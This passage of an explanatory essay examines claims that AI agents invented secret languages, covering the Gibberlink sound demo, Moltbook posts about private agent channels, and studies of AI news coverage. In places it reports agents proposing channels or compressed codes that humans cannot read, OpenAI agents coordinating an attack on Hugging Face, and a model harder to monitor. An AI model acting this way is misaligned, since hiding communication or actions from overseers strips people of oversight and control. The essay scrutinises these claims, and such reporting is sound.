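Noise in the room may drown out a tone or add one, so ggwave also sends extra bytes that the receiver can use to repair mistakes. The method, Reed–Solomon coding, works a little like drawing a line through points. Suppose a sender has to transmit the numbers 3 and 5. It treats them as the heights of a straight line at positions 1 and 2, finds that the line reaches 7 and 9 at positions 3 and 4, and sends 3, 5, 7, 9. If the receiver gets 3, 5, 1, 9, three of the points still lie on one line and the 1 does not, so the receiver can restore the 7. Real Reed–Solomon codes use more complicated curves and a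 special arithmetic, but they can also repair up to half as many wrong numbers as the sender added. Enough noise will defeat any such code, so ElevenLabs overstates the result by calling it "error-proof". Still, a surname or booking reference that gets through will almost certainly be right to the letter, which isn't guaranteed when a voice agent uses speech.

Anyone can decode the sounds. The package page for *ggwave* shows one command that turns the text "hello python" into sound and another that turns sound back into text, and neither needs a password or key. In the hotel booking, the decoded sounds continued an English conversation. Text on the screens showed the agents asking about dates and the number of guests while the devices chirped.

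### Does it save time?

Starkov wrote that generating speech for another machine was "a waste of compute, money, time, and environment". The case that it wastes time is weak, and is separate from the claim about computing.

The package page gives ggwave's rate as 8 to 16 bytes per second, depending on the settings. With one byte per letter or space, that is 8 to 16 characters per second. A person speaking 150 words a minute, at six characters a word including the space, says 15 characters per second. By these figures, ggwave ranges from about half the speed of ordinary speech to about the same speed. Hackaday calls it "slow", though it gives a slightly higher top rate of 160 bits, or 20 characters, per second.

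The agents could save time by being brief. "We're planning a wedding in June. Is the hotel free on the first Saturday?" has 74 characters. It takes about 4.9 seconds to say and between 4.6 and 9.3 seconds to send at the rates on the package page. "Wedding, first Saturday in June. Free?" has 38 characters, which take about 2.5 seconds to say and 2.4 to 4.8 seconds to send. Nearly all of the saving comes from the shorter wording, which two voice agents could use aloud. Knowing that the other party is a machine is useful because people expect some politeness on the phone, but agents can leave out the politeness without using a special sound.

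Using ggwave may save time between messages, because a voice agent has to guess from a pause that the other side has finished speaking, while ggwave explicitly marks the end of each message. In their published answers, the makers give no measurements of this saving or of the length of a whole call.

The video circulated with a claim that the protocol was "80% more efficient", which Luke Harries of ElevenLabs posted without explaining what he had measured. Infobip's page attributes the 80% to "the original demo data" and calls the tones "significantly faster than speech". The newsletter The AI Pulse describes an 80% cut in "conversion times" and credits the estimate to the head of an AI company that had no part in the project. If the 80% meant time saved on each message, the tones would have to carry the same words in a fifth of the time speech takes, or 75 characters per second, which is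 more than four times the highest rate on ggwave's page.

### Does it save computing?

The makers have a better case on computation. When two voice agents talk, one neural network has to generate the speech for every message and another has to recognise it. ggwave replaces both tasks with arithmetic simple enough that the library runs on the tiny chips inside household gadgets, so the computation needed for speech should almost disappear.

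However, the language model still has to write every message, and the switch doesn't reduce that cost. The AI Pulse also reports an estimate that Gibberlink cuts computing costs by about 90%. That would require speech to account for at least 90% of the computing cost of an ordinary call between agents. If speech accounted for half, replacing it could save no more than half. The share depends on the models, and a call that pairs a large language model with a cheap speech model would save little. Someone could easily test the estimate by running the same hundred bookings in speech and in Gibberlink, with the same word limits, and comparing the bills.

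The comparison with speech also makes ggwave look a little better than it is, because two computers with internet access could exchange the same text far more efficiently without sound. Gibberlink makes sense where the agents share only a phone line. The demonstration did not quite test that situation, since the tool ended the call before the tones began and the sound travelled between two devices in the same place. *Georgi Gerganov's Ggwave Offers Air-Gapped Comms Between Microcontrollers, Smartphones via Sound* gives ggwave's range as a little over three feet.

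The showcase page *Gibberlink* says that the system works over phone connections "with no special integrations", but that would not be true of every phone call. Traditional phone lines cut off sound above about 3,400 Hz, and ggwave's standard audible tones go up to about 6,330 Hz. Four of the six tones in the chord for "bed" would not get through. Newer high-definition calls carry a wider range, and engineers could move the tones lower, as the makers of dial-up modems had to.

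### Sixteen million views

The makers' own description already made the agents sound more independent than they were. In *Two AI Agents on a Phone Call Realize They're Both AI*, Pidkuiko (2025) wrote in the video's caption on 23 February that the agents "discovered they both are AI, and decided to switch". The caption also named ggwave and called it an open standard, so a careful reader could have seen that the format was not new. Gerganov shared the video the next day with a similar caption, in which the agents "realize" what they are and switch to "a superior audio signal". NewsX reproduced his post under a headline about a "secret language".

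By 26 February, NDTV had covered the story in *2 Agents On A Phone Call Realise They Are AI Bots* (2025), which described a "secret machine-only language". BroBible's *Video Of AI Chatbots Speaking To One Another Using A 'Secret Language'* reported more than 16 million views that week. The YouTuber Marques Brownlee and the writer Tim Urban shared the video. One widely seen post, quoted in the newsletter piece *Gibber Link Mode*, called it "something we can only describe as nightmare material".

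Most of these articles got the sequence of events right, because the video shows it, and their mistakes were about where the sound came from. Lokmat Times called Gibberlink "encrypted" and wrote that the bots "appeared to have developed their own secret language", but a few lines later credited Starkov and Pidkuiko with developing it. TechRadar wrote in *Two AI chatbots speaking to each other in their own special language* that the hackathon had prompted the creation of ggwave, which was already years old. BroBible, which had joined in the 2017 scare, was more accurate this time, writing that people could not understand the sounds "without a translator", which was available as a free web page.

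Starkov corrected the claim almost from the start, in his answers on LinkedIn. His answer to the question "Did AI agents come up with the protocol on their own?" begins "Nope!" ElevenLabs also published an accurate article explaining the prompts, the tool and the origin of ggwave, but its showcase page presented the same project as a secret.

Other clips imitated the Gibberlink demonstration. Nilsson-Julien (2025) examined one of them in *Can AI chatbots speak in their own 'secret' language?*, a June 2025 fact check for the broadcaster Euronews. In the clip, three chatbots discuss an employee's badge number and then switch to high-pitched noises. She asked Pidkuiko to review a number of such clips. He said that in many of them no signal was passing between the phones, and that someone had added the sounds afterwards and taken the visuals from ChatGPT. These clips were fakes of a real demonstration,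 which itself had little to do with a new language.

The fact check rightly concludes that Gibberlink is not secret, since the code is open and people wrote it, but it repeats the claim that AI "can communicate in its own language". It ends by saying that Facebook abandoned an experiment in 2017 after two programs began conversing in a language "which only they understood". It gives none of the context for that story, although the first corrections had appeared eight years earlier.

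### What a listener misses

People who found the video unsettling had a legitimate concern, because a person in the room can follow only the first half of the booking. If the agents had then agreed to a higher price or given away the caller's home address, nobody could have told from the sound.

Pidkuiko compares the tones to QR codes, which a phone camera can read. He told Nilsson-Julien that people see only black and white blocks in them, but "QR codes don't scare people." The comparison is fair as far as secrecy goes, but a person normally chooses to scan a QR code and then sees where it leads, whereas an agent on a call acts at once on what it hears. ggwave also has an ultrasonic setting, starting at 15,000 Hz, which many adults would hardly hear, so they might not know there was a message to decode.

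Both risks depend on what the people in charge choose to record. The agents in the video wrote text, which the program turned into sound and the screens displayed. Any company that uses such agents can store that text, which would be easier to check than a recording of a spoken call. ElevenLabs imagines that agents would settle the matter themselves and send "a simple text report back to the human in charge". Unlike a transcript, this report could leave out the price or the address, whether the agents had spoken in English or in chirps.

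### A call for a secret language on Moltbook

In the 2025 Gibberlink demonstration, AI agents really did exchange messages, using a format that people had supplied. In early 2026, people claimed that AI agents on Moltbook wanted their own language, and the evidence was mostly screenshots.

Moltbook, which opened on 28 January 2026, looks like the discussion site Reddit, except that only AI agents are supposed to post and people may only read. Most of the agents ran on OpenClaw, a program that lets a language model act on its owner's computer and accounts. The owner describes the agent's personality in a text file, and the agent checks the site every few hours and decides whether to write something. By 31 January, Moltbook was receiving nearly 43,000 posts a day.

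Some posts discussed encrypted channels that people could not read. Kahn quotes a technology site's report of an AI calling on others to "invent a secret language to avoid humans", and he mentions reports that the bots were discussing private channels "without human intervention". Reason (2026) quotes a New York Post headline that described the bots as "plotting humanity's downfall".

These reports confused encrypted channels with private languages. An encrypted channel hides ordinary English from outsiders, as messaging apps do, whereas a private language could be used in public because outsiders wouldn't understand it. Astral Codex Ten's *Moltbook* describes an agent called Eudaemon that claimed to have learned about an idea from Islamic philosophy in a "private conversation" with another agent. If that conversation took place, it is an example of a private channel. Agents on Moltbook could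 send each other direct messages from the start, though these turned out not to be very private.

### Who wrote the posts?

Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the risks of advanced AI, looked into three of the most widely shared screenshots about private communication. According to Reason, he found that one of the posts may never have existed and that the other two were linked to people marketing AI messaging apps. One of those two posts suggested that agents should create their own language, and it came from a bot "owned by a guy who is marketing an AI-to-AI messaging app".

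That is a strong reason for suspicion, because a language or channel just for agents is what such an app would offer. But it doesn't prove that the owner dictated the post. If an owner had filled an agent's personality file with talk about agent messaging, the agent might well bring the subject up without further prompting. In either case, the idea would have come from the owner's interests. Others also stated the finding with more certainty as they repeated it. Reason says a post "may have never existed", while Kahn writes that it "didn't actually exist".

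Another widely shared post claimed that bots were organising a platform where people could not read any of their content. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, shared it and called what was happening on Moltbook an incredible "sci-fi takeoff-adjacent thing". According to Complex, a man named Peter Girnus later said that he had written this manifesto himself in 20 minutes. Nobody seems to have confirmed this, and a false confession would have brought him attention too. But a person could have written it, because Gal Nagli of the security company Wiz found that he could get the credentials for any agent on the site and post in its name. He told Fortune (2026) that there was no way to verify whether an agent or a person had written a post. He could also edit existing posts, so a post's apparent author had not necessarily written it.

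People could post on Moltbook without exploiting a security hole. The site tried to keep them out with a test meant for agents, but *When Agents Talk* (2026), a study of risks on the platform, explains that a person could solve it by hand or with a language model and then post through the site's programming interface. The number of agents was also unreliable. In a post reproduced by NDTV, Nagli announced that his own agent had registered 500,000 accounts. Wiz found that the 1.5 million agents the site claimed to have were linked to about 17,000 people's accounts.

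### Reading the clock

In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to estimate from the timing of posts how much people were involved. An OpenClaw agent that follows its schedule should post at fairly regular intervals, while a person may tell an agent to post at any moment. For each account, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap. Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give about 0.18, while gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours have the same average but give about 1.3. Li counted accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1.0 as under human influence.

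Of the accounts that had posted at least five times, 15.3% were in the autonomous group, 54.8% were in the human-influenced group, and the rest were in between. Li also traced six viral phenomena and found that none began with a clearly autonomous agent. Four started with accounts that showed signs of human involvement, one started with suggestions built into the platform, and one showed a mixed pattern.

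The security breach provided a check because it took Moltbook offline for about 44 hours, and owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the site came back, 87.7% had irregular timing, far above their share overall, so the owners of irregular accounts were evidently paying attention.

Irregular timing may suggest that a person was paying attention to an agent, but it doesn't show that the person wrote the posts. An agent might also post irregularly because its computer kept going to sleep, and one that posts perfectly regularly might have been told to write about secret languages every four hours. Li found no significant connection between irregular posting and promotional wording or other signs of human prompting. The five-post minimum also left out more than four-fifths of the 55,932 agents in the data. The study makes it unlikely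 that the viral posts came spontaneously from independent machines, but it can't establish who wrote any one of them.

*When Agents Talk* says that the agents were "not fully autonomous" but that their behaviour was not simply the work of the people behind them. For example, an owner may set a topic and leave the language model to produce a manifesto that the owner would never have written.

### Did any agents use one?

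Even if agents had written all the posts about a secret language without any prompting, the posts would still have been proposals, written in English. Agents would have had to adopt a proposal before anyone could say that they had a language.

A convention needs repeated exchanges in which each side finds out whether the other has understood, and Moltbook had few of them. Li found that 93.8% of comments were direct replies to a post, with no further conversation below them. Agents almost never returned the comments they received. According to Li, other researchers found that about a third of all messages were duplicates of viral templates.

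Kahn also points out that, unlike the Facebook bots, the models on Moltbook had already been trained, and nothing they read there changed their weights. He thinks they asked for private channels because their training data contained so much science fiction and so many Reddit requests for private messages that a bot on this kind of site was likely to write such a post. This is a good explanation of the posts. The unchanged weights also rule out codes of the kind that agents learn through reward, but a language model can still pick up and use a notation that someone explains in the text it is given.

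*The Devil Behind Moltbook* (2026) reports that an agent called SendItHighor rejected English as too wordy, ambiguous and wasteful of tokens, and proposed a compressed syntax. According to the paper, other agents could parse the syntax, suggested improvements and proposed using it to control internet-connected devices too. The paper says the proposal became a "local consensus standard" within a few exchanges, and calls this "language encryption".

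If the replies are as the paper describes them, this is the closest anything on Moltbook came to a shared code. But language models readily agree with proposals and will suggest improvements to almost any scheme a user describes. The agents would have been using the syntax if one had later sent new information in it to another, such as a time or a file name, and the other had acted on it correctly. The word "encryption" is also wrong, because the author posted the notation on a public website, where anyone could read it or ask a language model to translate it.

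The supposed efficiency is doubtful too. Tokenizers give common English words a single token, while an unfamiliar abbreviation may be split into three or four. A message can therefore look shorter on the page but use more tokens. Running both versions through a tokenizer would show which uses fewer, and a syntax that saved no tokens would have no practical advantage to explain its spread. People could also prompt an agent or post in its name, so the paper's description of the change as spontaneous needs evidence about who was behind SendItHighor as well as the text of its posts.

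A few months later, OpenAI agents went to great lengths to coordinate during their July 2026 attack on the AI platform Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report for METR by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), quotes one of the agents' messages, which consists of English words and abbreviations joined by underscores. Judging by that message, the agents communicated in clipped but mostly readable English.

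## Studies of how AI research is reported

The stories about Facebook's bots, DALL-E 2 and Gibberlink are a poor sample of reporting on AI, because people remember them for what went wrong. Finding out whether such mistakes are typical requires articles that were not chosen for their errors. Several teams of researchers have gathered such articles, but they mostly counted who speaks in them, what they are about and whether they show AI in a good or bad light, and did not check whether the claims were true.

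### Who supplies the story

In *An Industry-Led Debate*, Brennen, Howard and Nielsen (2018) studied eight months of AI coverage in six mainstream British outlets. They found that journalists often repeated the industry's own claims about AI's value. Nielsen's later overview, *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, reports that nearly 60% of the articles concerned an industry product, initiative or announcement. Industry accounted for 33% of the different sources in the articles, almost twice the share from universities.

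The university's own announcement, the Oxford Internet Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry and industry sources* (2018), seems to have misstated that last figure. It gives 33% as the share of articles "based on industry sources", which is different from industry's share of distinct sources. If ten articles all quote the same chief executive and five of them each also quote a different professor, industry accounts for one of the six sources but appears in every article.

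Industry-led coverage can start a scare. Facebook's blog post of June 2017 was an industry announcement, so the first articles about the bots would have been among the 60% counted as industry-led. Counting sources also doesn't show how a claim spreads between outlets, and the shutdown story grew as outlets copied it.

Hernandes and Corsi (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence in Brazilian News*, came across some of this borrowing. They used a program to sort 3,560 articles from 13 popular news outlets into topics, based on which words tended to occur together, and then read the ten most typical articles on each topic. The largest topic, AI at work, accounted for 1,089 articles, or 31%. The most common four-word phrase in the collection was "The New York Times". Some articles containing the phrase were about the newspaper's lawsuit against OpenAI, but others used the newspaper as their source.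 Hernandes and Corsi also point out that specialist reporters are expensive and rare, so newsrooms often give technical subjects to generalists. Their method does not show how accurate the articles were.

### Is the coverage alarmist?

Nielsen reports that many computer scientists complain in private that coverage of AI is relentlessly negative and obsessed with "killer robots". But he also cites a review by Brause and colleagues of 30 published studies, most of which found "largely positive evaluations and economic framing".

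More recent counts mostly agree. In *Covering AI in Danish business*, Vestergaard, Lind and Scharnberg (2026) rated 498 articles from 2025 by their headlines and subheadings, and found 47% positive, 32% neutral and 21% negative. They looked only at articles about AI in Danish companies, where good news is likely. *The Artificial Intelligence Narrative*, a preprint about 20,581 headlines from August 2024 to July 2025, reports mostly neutral to positive sentiment. That period includes the weeks when Gibberlink went viral, but the rises in coverage came in October and January.

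Results can depend on who or what rates the articles. *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence* (Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker, 2025) compared human readers with a program on the same material. It used print articles published from November 2020 to November 2022 in one quality paper and one tabloid from each of the United States, Britain, Germany and Switzerland. Eleven trained coders recorded every interpretation of AI in 1,588 articles, who offered it, and whether it was for or against AI, if either.

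The coders most often found AI presented as progress (35.5% of interpretations), usually favourably. Progress was also the most common theme the program found (29.6%), but it rated most of those passages as unfavourable. Zai and colleagues attribute this to the program's insensitivity to context. For example, an article about software that finds deadly tumours early is favourable, but it contains many words like "deadly" and "tumour".

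Human coders are the better judges here, though they are not perfect. The researchers measured agreement between coders with

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

and got 0.70 for the interpretations. If each coder was choosing among ten options, chance agreement would be 10%, so a κ of 0.70 means that two coders agreed about 73% of the time.

Journalists supplied 62.6% of the interpretations, compared with 13.4% from business and 11.5% from scientists, so sources cannot be blamed for everything. This is consistent with the British study, which counted journalists' sources but not their own comments. The sample includes June 2022, when the DALL-E 2 story appeared, but the study left out websites, where that story mostly ran.

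These findings are evidence against the idea that the press treats AI mainly as a threat. They are much less useful for judging whether it exaggerates, because an exaggerated claim can be positive. The headline "Google's AI translation tool creates own secret language" contains no obviously negative word, and a program might well rate it neutral or positive.

### After ChatGPT

Most of the studies in Nielsen's overview predate the boom in coverage that followed the launch of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) compares coverage in the six months before and the six months after that date, using 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites. A program labelled the kind of situation that each sentence about AI described, such as a warning or a risk. Two people then read 200 of the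 danger-related sentences from each period.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Articles per month | 132 | 842 |
| Articles with at least one danger-related label | 37.7% | 44.8% |
| Danger-related share of all labels | 1.76% | 2.19% |
| Sampled danger sentences with AI as the source, first reader | 35% | 64% |
| The same, second reader | 31% | 67.5% |

The last two rows cover only sentences that the program had already linked to danger, so they do not mean that two thirds of AI coverage presented AI as a threat. Many of the new sentences were about specific misuse, such as fraud. The share describing a broad or unspecified threat from AI about doubled, to 28% by one reader's count and 30.5% by the other's. These sentences are closest in tone to the Facebook scare. The study can't show that ChatGPT caused the change or that the warnings were unjustified.

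The paper's abstract says that media attention rose "tenfold", but the monthly averages in its text give a factor of 6.4.

Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, asked whether the negative tone of AI coverage has much to do with AI itself. They collected 8,924 articles about AI, published between January 2022 and September 2024 by 12 English-language outlets in North America, China, India and the Middle East, and added 4,000 articles that were not mainly about AI. They used two language models to identify the moral of each story and rate it as positive, neutral or negative.

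Piper and Pearman conclude that much of the caution about AI reflects a general tendency in North American news. In North America, 33.1% of the AI articles were negative, compared with 12.8% to 14.7% in the other regions, but 40.8% of the North American comparison articles were also negative, well above the other regions. North American articles about AI were 15.1 percentage points more likely to have a cautionary moral, and adjusting for sentiment reduced the gap to 5.0 points.

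The argument is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than it looks from the numbers. The rating instructions printed in the paper are for rating how AI comes across in the story. If the models got the same instructions for the comparison articles, their ratings are a poor measure of how negative those articles were in general. The adjustment is also partly circular, since a story that warns about AI will nearly always get a negative rating. The list of cautionary morals also includes "privacy", "fairness" and "trust", so a story can count as cautionary without being alarming.

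None of these studies weights articles by readership. If 40 articles in an average month after ChatGPT's launch had repeated a story like the Facebook one, they would have made up less than 5% of Ryazanov and colleagues' sample, but they could have been the only articles about AI that some people remembered. The computer scientists' complaints can therefore be sincere even if coverage is mostly positive.

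### Where exaggeration begins

Research on health news offers a way to trace where exaggeration begins. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner et al., BMJ, 2014) compared 462 press releases from 20 leading British universities with the journal papers they described and with 668 news stories. The study counted a release or story as exaggerated if it claimed more than the journal paper did.

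| Kind of claim | Releases that exaggerated | News that exaggerated when the release did | News that exaggerated when the release did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Cause and effect | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Animal results applied to people | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Journalists evidently took much of the exaggeration from the press releases, and there was little evidence that exaggerating brought the research more coverage. The study was observational, so it can't prove that toning down a release would tone down the news. Scientists who exaggerate in a release may also exaggerate in interviews, for example.

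Thais (2024) argues in *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* that AI hype starts partly with researchers' own wording. One of her examples is a paper that described a Go-playing system as working "without human knowledge", although people had used their understanding of the game to build it. Thais doesn't measure how often this happens, but Facebook's blog and Daras's Twitter post both fit her argument, since each supplied the claim that a system had a language.

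However, the claim about a panicked shutdown came from other outlets, so comparing releases with news stories would detect the error but could not trace it to Facebook. The BMJ study also used the journal papers as its standard, which is less reliable in AI, where researchers often publicise work before peer review. The claim about the interlingua is worded more confidently in the conclusion of Google's paper than in its abstract, so a news story could have matched the conclusion exactly and still claimed too much.

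Researchers could adapt the method to a few hundred AI announcements, comparing each one with the experiment, the paper and the news stories, including later copies. This would show how much of the exaggeration enters at each step.

### What headlines and corrections do to readers

Several of the articles about the Facebook bots had a misleading headline above a more accurate text. Ecker, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2014) tested this combination in *The Effects of Subtle Misinformation in News Headlines*. One of their articles reported a small recent rise in burglaries within a longer decline, so a headline could truthfully stress either trend. People who read the whole article still remembered the trend in the headline better. With opinion articles, a misleading headline affected the conclusions that readers drew. If a slanted but true headline can do this, the Independent's unchanged headline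 about Facebook's robots probably made its corrected text less effective, although the experiment did not test false headlines of that kind.

Readers can also keep relying on a claim after it has been corrected. In *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect*, Johnson and Seifert (1994) had people read a series of reports about a warehouse fire. An early report mentioned flammable materials in a closet, and a later one said that the closet had been empty. Many readers accepted the correction but still used the materials to explain the fire. They relied on the materials less when the correction offered another cause, such as arson.

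The best corrections of the Facebook story gave readers a different explanation for why the runs ended. But a wrong explanation may last just as well. The "software bug" explanation in The Register, for example, was simple but also wrong.

*A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation in the Face of Correction* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2020) combined 32 studies with a total of 6,527 participants. On average, false claims still had a small influence after they were corrected, with a correlation of magnitude 0.05, or about 0.25% of the variation in people's answers. Corrections worked less well if people had met the false claim several times or if the correction came late, and both conditions applied to the Facebook story. However, many people who saw the headlines in 2017 probably never came across a correction, whereas every participant in an experiment gets one.

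### Does it matter if an AI "invents" something?

The sentence "An AI invented its own language" presents the program as the one that acted. Experimental evidence is mixed on whether human-like wording of this kind makes people trust machines too much, as writers often worry. Inie and colleagues (2024), in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, showed 954 people descriptions of fictional AI products, some with human-like wording and some without. Overall, people did not trust the products more when the descriptions were human-like, and the type of product affected trust more than the wording did.

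Human-like wording may have more effect on whom people hold responsible. In *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (2020), Epstein and colleagues described an AI system to some participants as a tool and to others as an agent. The wording changed how human the system seemed and how participants divided responsibility between it and the humans involved. This is closer to the Gibberlink case, where many viewers credited the agents with a sound format that Gerganov had written. Neither experiment tested a claim about an invented language, so the comparison is only suggestive.

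It is also unclear whether news coverage has become more likely to describe AI as if it were a person. Ryazanov and colleagues found that the share of sentences about AI in which it thinks, knows or speaks fell from 3.22% to 2.33% after ChatGPT's launch, although the number of such sentences rose because there was much more coverage. Their count includes harmless uses such as "the AI can learn" and leaves out human names and pronouns applied to AI.

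### When a story leaves the program behind

*If software is narrative* (Natale, 2018) offers a broader explanation of why such stories spread. The media scholar Simone Natale argues that a program has a "biography", meaning the stories people tell about it over its lifetime. Most people can't see how software works, so they rely on these stories to make sense of it. A story can become very different from the program it describes, and familiar plots contribute to this. Natale opens with Facebook's bots, which he calls "a quite innocuous piece of software" that gave rise to a new panic about an AI apocalypse.

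His main case is ELIZA, the chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology between 1964 and 1966. ELIZA searched the user's sentence for keywords and rearranged it according to fixed rules. If someone typed that her boyfriend had made her come here, the program returned "YOUR BOYFRIEND MADE YOU COME HERE". When it found no keyword, it could reply with a stock phrase such as "Please go on". In its best-known version it played a psychotherapist, which let it keep a conversation going while adding almost nothing.

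Weizenbaum wanted his program ELIZA to show that a computer's intelligence was an illusion. But two opposite stories grew up around it, one about how easily people are fooled and another in which machines really think and understand. Both were about the same few rules, so the program cannot explain why people believed one or the other. Natale adds that the stories about ELIZA gave later chatbot programmers goals to work towards, and that stories about AI can influence how governments regulate it.

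This fits the Facebook case well in one respect, because the story took on a plot from the *Terminator* films that had no basis in what the bots did, and it outlasted the experiment by years. Natale himself repeats part of that story when he writes that Facebook had "shut off the project", although the project continued.

His emphasis on the obscurity of software explains the Facebook story less well. The false claim was about what Facebook's researchers did and why, which a reporter could check without understanding a neural network. Obscurity better explains the word "secret" in the Google story.

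Public unease about AI does not come only from the familiar plots Natale discusses. He notes that the internal workings of neural networks are "hardly accessible", and Thais describes a "profound disconnect" between progress in AI and scientific understanding of how the systems function. Someone who read in 2017 that Facebook had panicked was misinformed about the event, but would have been correct to think that people can't easily tell what goes on inside these systems. OpenAI's report that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor is a better reason for concern than the Facebook story.

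But an inaccurate story can still lead people with reasonable concerns to worry about the wrong thing. Readers of the 2017 headlines learned to fear gibberish, whereas the findings about Astra are mostly about what was left out of readable text.
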